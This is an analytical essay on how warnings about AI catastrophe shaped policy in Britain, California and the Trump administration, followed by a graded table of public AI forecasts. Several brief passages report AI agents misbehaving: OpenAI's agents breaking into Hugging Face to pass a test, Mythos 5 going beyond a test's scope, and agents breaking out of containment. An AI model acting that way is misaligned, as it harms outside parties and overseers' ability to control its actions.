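Experiments avoid these problems by assigning warnings at random, but they measure the effect only minutes later, on people paid to read them. To learn how September's warnings affected public opinion, a pollster would have needed to question the same people about extinction in the first and third weeks of the month, and to ask which warnings they had seen. Even then, the effect of the warnings might have been hard to separate from that of other news. OpenAI announced its solution to a famous mathematical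 problem on the day Coxon resigned, and some people may have found that more alarming than what he wrote.

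## What have the warnings done to policy?

In 2023, warnings of AI catastrophe helped produce an international summit and the first government bodies for testing advanced AI, although no AI system had yet caused anything like a catastrophe. By autumn 2026, governments were also reacting to real break-ins. Elections, rivalry with China and the desire to attract investment influenced their decisions throughout, so a law or institute that followed a warning may have had other causes.

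### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

On 29 March 2023, a week after the pause letter, the British government published a plan for AI that promised light regulation and no new regulator. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and their joint statement listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. The extinction statement came out six days later. On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.

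The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not mention extinction. Britain also commissioned the scientific review, led by Bengio, that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

The warnings probably explain much of this. The British government changed its emphasis within ten weeks, without any accident or attack to prompt it. But GPT-4 had just come out, and Sunak also wanted Britain to have a leading role in a growing industry. The effect of the warnings is clearer in the budget. In April, before the extinction statement, the government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, partly to build up British capabilities. At the summit this taskforce became the AI Safety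 Institute, whose main job was to test companies' models for dangers. The alarm that spring seems to have changed what the money was for.

The United States announced its own institute during the summit. Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. The order had mixed origins. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy, lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination and disruption to jobs among its subjects. Campaigners had worked on those issues for years, independently of the warnings about extinction. Bruce Reed, a Biden aide, also told a reporter that the president had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and that it had given him plenty more to worry about.

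By February 2025, politicians had lost interest in the word "safety". The next big summit, in Paris, had "Action" in its title instead, and Vice President JD Vance told the audience that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month, and the Americans dropped "safety" from the name of theirs in June. Both institutes kept testing models. The British one, set up in 2023, was still useful in 2026, when it caught Mythos 5 going beyond the scope of a test.

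### California's two bills

California's Senate Bill 1047 is a good test of what warnings can achieve on their own, because its supporters had no serious incident to cite. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It was co-sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had organised the extinction statement.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The state could have sued a developer over a model that caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Hinton, Bengio, Musk and more than 100 employees of AI companies supported the bill.

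Opponents used soundbites too. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, warned that software developers could go to jail. Early versions of the bill made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's safety, but that was a much narrower threat, and legislators removed it in August. Others said the bill would crush start-ups, though very few start-ups spend $100 million on training a model. A better objection came from developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter. They feared being held responsible for what strangers did with the copies. Legislators narrowed this part of the bill, but not enough to satisfy Meta, which released its models openly.

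Both chambers passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), he thought the bill could burden the state's AI companies and hinder innovation, and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might prove just as disruptive. The objection about smaller models is more a reason for a different law than for no law. Newsom didn't dismiss the danger, and wrote in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

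Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended making companies disclose more. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, did that, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as the law is called, makes large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. The law does not require outside audits, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company worth hundreds of billions.

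Warnings were therefore enough, without an incident, to get a demanding bill through a legislature, but the governor vetoed it. A year later, they were enough for a mild bill to become law. That law still drew on the warnings, since its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control.

### The United States in autumn 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* describes his administration's plan, which removed regulations but prioritized evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity.

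In May 2026 the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). It was responding to models that could find security flaws very quickly, beginning with Mythos. Officials had learned of Mythos through a company's warning, but the model already existed by then. When Coxon resigned in September, the government had been moving towards more oversight for at least four months.

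On Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump posted that talk of AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) describes the posts as a reply to Amodei, Altman and Musk, who wanted more government oversight. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) notes that Trump put AI doom in the same category as climate change and the Russia investigation. Trump's adviser David Sacks had already blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

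The "hoax" posts are the clearest direct effect of the September warnings on the US government, and they were the opposite of what the speakers wanted. But Trump had opposed AI regulation for years, so the warnings probably changed his language more than his position.

On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it "a start". The accord relies on the industry to police itself, but the same day *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's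 models began hacking outsiders.

The accord added board oversight, but much of it repeated earlier promises. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised President Biden that they would have their models tested internally and externally before release.

Trump also ordered the federal government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House *Fact Sheet*, 2026). "Superintelligence" in a federal document can now mean a chatbot, so readers will find it even harder to tell which system a claim is about.

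On 4 October Trump named a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force's stated purpose was to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests.

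Meanwhile the American testing institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was losing its independence. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House. By 8 November, the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

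On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Eleven days later, in the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, Amodei proposed a law that would require frontier labs to accept risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs. The government could block risky training, and labs would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. Sacks called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture".

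On 3 December officials met the six signatories and agreed on deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, reports that each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

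The wording of the December agreement suggests that incidents influenced it more than predictions did. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which describes what happened at Hugging Face and has little to do with extinction. Basu also reads the agreement as a response to the summer's safety failures. Political pressure may have produced a similar agreement anyway, since data centres and AI had become a liability for Republicans before the November midterm elections and a voluntary agreement was an easy response. The warnings may have made the White House act sooner, but the people who issued them did not get the binding rules they had asked for.

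### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that doom headlines distract individuals. Institutions are a harder test of the distraction hypothesis, because ministries have fixed budgets and parliaments have limited time.

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday encouraged nations to race for the technology and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Bristow and colleagues report a related complaint, that those warning of extinction were better at placing sympathetic people in influential positions.

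Swoboda and colleagues divide the argument into four claims: that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy while they call for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist. They find these claims largely unsupported. For example, ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and tobacco and energy executives gained influence over policy while playing risks down. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper is not neutral, but readers can check the claim about legislation against the laws governments have passed.

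Those laws mostly concern present harms. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI, including several on deepfakes. Biden's order covered discrimination and privacy as well as catastrophic risk. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent, but no federal statute dealt with loss of control. Most of the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, concerns uses such as hiring and policing.

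The evidence about attention and money supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Google searches for algorithmic bias and for prominent critics of AI companies mostly held steady or rose after the warnings of spring 2023, with copyright as a possible exception. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its previous grant. But Ford was never likely to spend that money on preventing an AI takeover, so a funder that pays for both kinds of work would be a better test.

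The best evidence that the warnings distracted policymakers from other harms comes from Britain. Three of the four discussions of risk at the Bletchley summit dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other national and international processes were better suited to problems such as bias. In February 2024 the government gave its regulators £10 million to prepare for AI, a tenth of what it had promised the taskforce. But the regulators also had their own budgets, and nobody knows whether they would have received more without the summit.

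According to the distraction hypothesis, concern about extinction and concern about present harms compete for attention, so one should gain when the other loses. Both lost in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order and ended both the safety reports and the work on discrimination. The Action Plan later brought back the part connected with national security, but it also told the government's standards agency to remove misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. Britain's renamed institute also said it would not focus on bias. The survival of work on catastrophic risk but not fairness fits the distraction hypothesis, but the political fight over "woke AI" explains it better, since the administration that cut the work on fairness was also dismissive of people who warn of catastrophe.

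### What the companies lobbied for

Most of the companies did not lobby for the rules they asked for in speeches, which is evidence against the theory that they were using alarm to bring about regulatory capture.

| Company | What its leader said | What it did about actual rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman asked for licences and compulsory tests in 2023 | Opposed SB 1047, then asked Washington in 2025 to override state AI laws |
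| Google | Hassabis wanted AI risk taken as seriously as climate change | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg and LeCun mostly dismissed the danger | Opposed SB 1047 and funded political groups to back AI-friendly candidates |
| xAI | Musk has called for oversight since 2014 | Musk backed SB 1047, and xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code for AI models |
| Anthropic | Amodei called for binding rules in 2026 | Pressed for a weaker SB 1047, then gave it cautious support, and endorsed SB 53 |

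OpenAI's record is the hardest to reconcile with its speeches. In June 2023, while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation, *Time* reported that the company had told European officials the year before that its general-purpose models were not in themselves high-risk. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, two former employees wrote of Altman, "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it." OpenAI said such rules should be federal, which would be more convincing if it had then pressed as hard for a strict federal law. This looks like ordinary lobbying by a company that wants fewer rules, which can be explained without a conspiracy to spread alarm.

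Overriding state laws without replacing them would suit the companies. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* describes a proposal to override state laws without creating a new regulatory body.

The charge of capture fits Anthropic best because, as Karpf argued, it already does much of what Amodei wants the law to require. But SB 1047 exempted cheaper models, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so neither would have hurt small rivals much. The proposed wait would bind whichever company had the strongest model, which may well be Anthropic itself. However, making every company wait would also preserve the leaders' advantage. Much would depend on where Congress set the threshold.

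Anthropic would also be giving more power to a government it doesn't control. By September the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk, and the administration had temporarily banned one of its advanced models. Given this hostility, Anthropic probably doesn't expect to capture its regulator.

Trump and Sacks also made accusations that are hard to reconcile. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks said the rules would serve the companies. The same plan could ruin one firm and help another, but it can't easily both ruin and help Anthropic.

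The accord that Sacks praised is a better example of regulatory capture than Amodei's plan, which he attacked. Amodei's plan would let someone outside the company say no, while under the accord the companies set their own internal standards, hire their own auditors, and have their own boards check compliance.

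## Whose public claims have held up?

Governments had to respond to the warnings before anyone could check them. The deadlines for some older claims about AI have since passed, but people who grade those claims can reach opposite conclusions. AI Forecast Ledger is a small website that tracks "the loudest" predictions. In August 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted five predictions that events had settled, only one of which had come true. Two months later, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and concluded that most people had expected too little.

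Both could be right, because they assessed different claims. Highly publicized predictions tend to come from executives and famous scientists, and people remember the extreme ones. Todd looked mainly at forecasters' answers to predefined questions about test scores and revenue.

### Eight pairs of claims

The table pairs claims on eight subjects to avoid favouring either side. The upper claim in each pair is that AI would do more, or do it sooner, and the lower one is that it would do less. Every claim comes from a named speaker, publication or group, and events up to early December 2026 give some evidence of whether it was right. Of the people not mentioned so far, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, Tyler Cowen is an economist and Nate Silver is an election forecaster. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* is a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

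| Speaker | Date | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | About half of Anthropic's code after seven months, over 80% after 14 | Too early |
| Redwood Research | October 2025 | It will take more like 9 to 15 months | The same | About right |
| Schmidt | July 2025 | AI will make major advances in mathematics | AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 | Right |
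| Marcus | 2025 | Schmidt's forecast is "pure fantasy" | The same | Wrong |
| Cowen | 2025 | AI will match top human forecasters in one to two years | Roughly level by summer 2026, though some dispute this | Probably right |
| Silver | 2025 | It will take 10 to 15 years | The same | Probably wrong |
| Musk | 2024 | AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | It was not | Wrong |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% chance of AI reaching Mathematical Olympiad gold as early as it did | AI reached gold standard in July 2025 | Far too low |
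| Todd | March 2025 | The methods behind recent progress will keep working through 2028 | Progress sped up | Right so far |
| UnHerd | Early 2026 | Larger models are no longer sure to be better, as the plateau talk of 2025 had it | Models kept improving quickly | Wrong about a plateau, unproven about size |
| Hinton | 2016 | Deep learning will beat radiologists within five years, so stop training them | The number of US radiologists rose | Wrong about jobs |
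| Most forecasters | 2025 | AI will have no large effect on employment by late 2026 | No large effect by October 2026 | Right |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Mythos is too good at finding software flaws for general release | It found over 10,000 serious flaws within weeks | Right about ability, untested on harm |
| Marcus | April 2026 | Mythos is "probably not as bad as they say" | The same | Doubtful |
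| Wiener | 1960 | A machine may pursue its target harmfully before people notice | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to pass a test | Right |
| Brookings | July 2025 | AI does nothing unless people tell it to | Nobody had told the agents to break in | Misleading |

The speakers who expected more did better in five pairs, and those who expected less did better on code and jobs. Musk and the superforecasters were both wrong. Choosing different subjects would change this count, so the reasons behind the verdicts are more useful than the total.

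### Amodei's 90%

Amodei did not specify whose code he meant, so his forecast is hard to grade. He also said that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI wrote essentially all code. A photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) omitted the "may".

After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Amodei still told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When pressed, he said it applied to many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research put the company's average at around 50% and was troubled less by the missed prediction than by Amodei's failure to admit it. The Redwood author takes AI risk seriously, and gives misaligned AI a roughly 20% chance of taking over the world within ten years.

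In January, Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic engineer who put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%". *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June report on recursive self-improvement, gives a figure of more than 80% for May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. So Amodei correctly predicted a huge change but was wrong about how many months it would take.

It is less clear how far the rest of the software industry has come. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made 4.5% of public code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. That figure leaves out private code and every other company's AI. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) returns to the prediction a year later and concludes that AI might well be generating 90% of new code by that point. This was a guess,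 though the blogger had saved the prediction expecting to mock it.

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of that size is reasonable for a ten-year forecast but very large for a forecast of three to six months. In January 2026 he predicted that AI might be doing most of software engineers' work in six to twelve months, a claim that can be checked in January 2027.

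### The plateau, and two surprises

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) observes that public arguments about AI rarely lead to precise forecasts that could turn out false. Much of the talk of a plateau in 2025, for example, named neither a test nor a date. Existing measures show no plateau. Anthropic reports that the length of software tasks its best model could complete, measured by how long they take a person, rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that.

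The narrower claim, that size alone no longer guarantees improvement, may still be right. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated, with great uncertainty, that no leading company had done a much larger training run than the one behind GPT-4.5, which was released a year earlier. If that is right, much of the progress in 2025 came from other methods, such as giving models longer to reason.

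AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. More than 1,000 AI researchers answered AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, and the median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

AI's skill at forecasting was a smaller surprise. The Forecasting Research Institute recounts that Cowen and Silver disagreed about it on a podcast. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) then withdrew his year-old opinion that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

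*Not So Fast*, from the superforecasters' own organisation, Good Judgment, objects that the institute's test did not let superforecasters discuss questions in teams and update their answers, as they normally do. The objection is reasonable, but a separate contest that summer was also close. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. Even if Good Judgment is right about the best teams, ten years looks much too long.

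### Jobs

In 2016, Hinton called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, amid a shortage. Headcount is a fair test of his advice to stop training radiologists, but not of his separate claim that software would read scans better than people do.

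Amodei's best-known forecast about work has not been settled yet. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), the host reminded him that he had said AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Todd found no large effects on employment or economic output by October 2026. But AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a Stanford finding that entry-level employment was down 19% in the fields AI affects. If AI caused that drop, it is an early sign that Amodei was partly right, and the drop would be too small relative to the whole economy to show up in national figures. The same page cites a report that Meta had abandoned a plan to replace 60% of the staff on some teams with agents.

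Verdicts on predictions about AI agents in 2025 depend heavily on who grades them. AI Forecast Ledger counts Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce that year as a miss. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged their own prediction for the same year, that AI agents would function more like employees, to be fairly accurate. They were thinking mainly of programming, where agents had caught on, while agents that order food or book trips had not.

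### Hacking and disobedience

Forecasters underestimated how good AI would become at hacking. Epoch AI, a research group, helped analyse a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. The median forecaster expected AI to solve 62% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking puzzles, by the end of the year. The best result was 82%. Some forecasters had thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores on such a test.

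Whether a prediction of misuse comes true depends on what criminals try to do as well as what models can do. For example, little of the abuse that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 appeared. Anthropic reports that Mythos found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity flaws in its first weeks. That shows what an attacker could have found, but not how many attackers would have tried, so Marcus's bet is in doubt but not lost.

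Wiener gave no date for his warning about machines, but events confirmed it 66 years later. The Brookings sentence is harder to judge because it was literally true of OpenAI's agents but misled anyone it reassured.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used to doubt warnings of an AI takeover. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he writes that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved Millennium problems. He thinks that time has come, and compares people who name a new test each time one is met to operators of a shell game. His recollection is weaker evidence than a dated forecast, since nobody can check what his colleagues would have said. But his complaint suggests that both sides would benefit from writing down beforehand what would change their minds.

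### Todd's review

Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders expected it slightly too soon. His rule of thumb is that what a company leader expects in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, Todd forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading labs by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

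Todd gives two reasons for his misses. He assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly return to its earlier pace. He also underestimated how quickly test scores climb once they leave the bottom of the scale, where going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

Todd has a stake in the answer, because critics had accused him of believing executives' hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. He does publish his own errors. A bigger problem is that the misses are not independent. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasters will be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue at once, so a long list of underestimates may reflect a single mistake about the pace of progress.

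The 2022 tournament results agree with Todd's review. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given it 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so the superforecasters were not simply pessimistic about all technology.

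The forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis are an exception to Todd's "almost everyone". Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated the best score on a standard programming test, forecasting 88% when it was 80.9%, and underestimated the revenue of three leading labs by almost half. They evidently read the trends well despite being unusually worried about AI. They were largely recruited through an AI newsletter and posts on X, and three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction.

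Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, the scenario they published with colleagues in April 2025, in which AI automates its own development during 2027. In February 2026 they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimates for Anthropic to argue, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that the speedup AI gives to research was five months ahead of the scenario. These are self-assessments, and they depend on the measure used.

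### Patel and Erdil

Dwarkesh Patel had long argued that AI models were less useful because they couldn't learn on the job. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that AI should match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

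AI's advances in mathematics changed his mind. He concedes that AI has mostly solved well-defined problems and shown little sign of inventing new fields, but he argues that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand things while a lab mainly wants a model that scores higher, which it can check quickly. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) quotes a reply from a reader who uses AI at work every day: "this is not what I am seeing at all". Both may be right about their own experience, since office tasks are seldom as easy to check as a proof.

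In a discussion that Patel (2026) published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10% to 20%. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep making AI research much more efficient without more computer chips or data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that they could. His median date for full automation is 2040. His predictions for 2027, which anyone can check in a year, are AI that can beat any video game on the online shop Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

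### What a track record can't settle

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by waiting, because no one would be left to check it if it came true, and survival would be little evidence either way. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 0.1%. Their forecasts imply a 90% and a 99.9% chance that humanity survives the decade, so if people are still here in 2036, that favours the second person by a factor of only 1.11.

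A warning may also prevent what it predicts. Companies that repaired their software with Mythos's help may now avoid attacks that would otherwise have happened. Researchers can partly check this by comparing them with similar companies that had no early access, but there is no such comparison group for warnings about all of humanity.

Someone can also be right about capability and wrong about catastrophe. If recent progress had made the first of Carlsmith's six steps, the arrival of highly capable agents, certain, and his other five numbers stayed the same, his overall probability of catastrophe would rise only from about 5% to about 8%. The remaining disagreement is about whether people can make such agents safe and recover from mistakes.

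The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) questions whether AI forecasters' accuracy carries over from ordinary questions, where they match top humans, to unusual ones, where they may do worse.

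### How much weight to give each kind of speaker

AI company leaders' forecasts of what models will be able to do in the next year or two are worth considering, allowing for a delay of up to a year. Musk's failed prediction is a reason to trust narrow forecasts more than sweeping ones. Companies' published figures are a better guide to their achievements than their leaders' interviews. Redwood Research believes specific claims in Anthropic's system cards but not Amodei's offhand remarks.

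Superforecasters have earned trust on politics and economics, but their forecasts of AI capability have been too low since at least 2022, which is a reason to adjust them upwards. AI researchers can explain how a system works, but their forecasts for mathematics were off by nearly three decades, so their dates are less reliable than their explanations. Extending the recent trend may predict next year's test scores better than any individual can. In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts did not outperform an algorithm that extended recent trends, although many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

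Sceptics have been most reliable about deadlines and jobs, where employers, customers and laws slow the effects of a new ability, and least reliable when they said that AI could not do something at all. Neither Hubinger nor LeCun has a track record on extinction, so readers have to judge them by their arguments.
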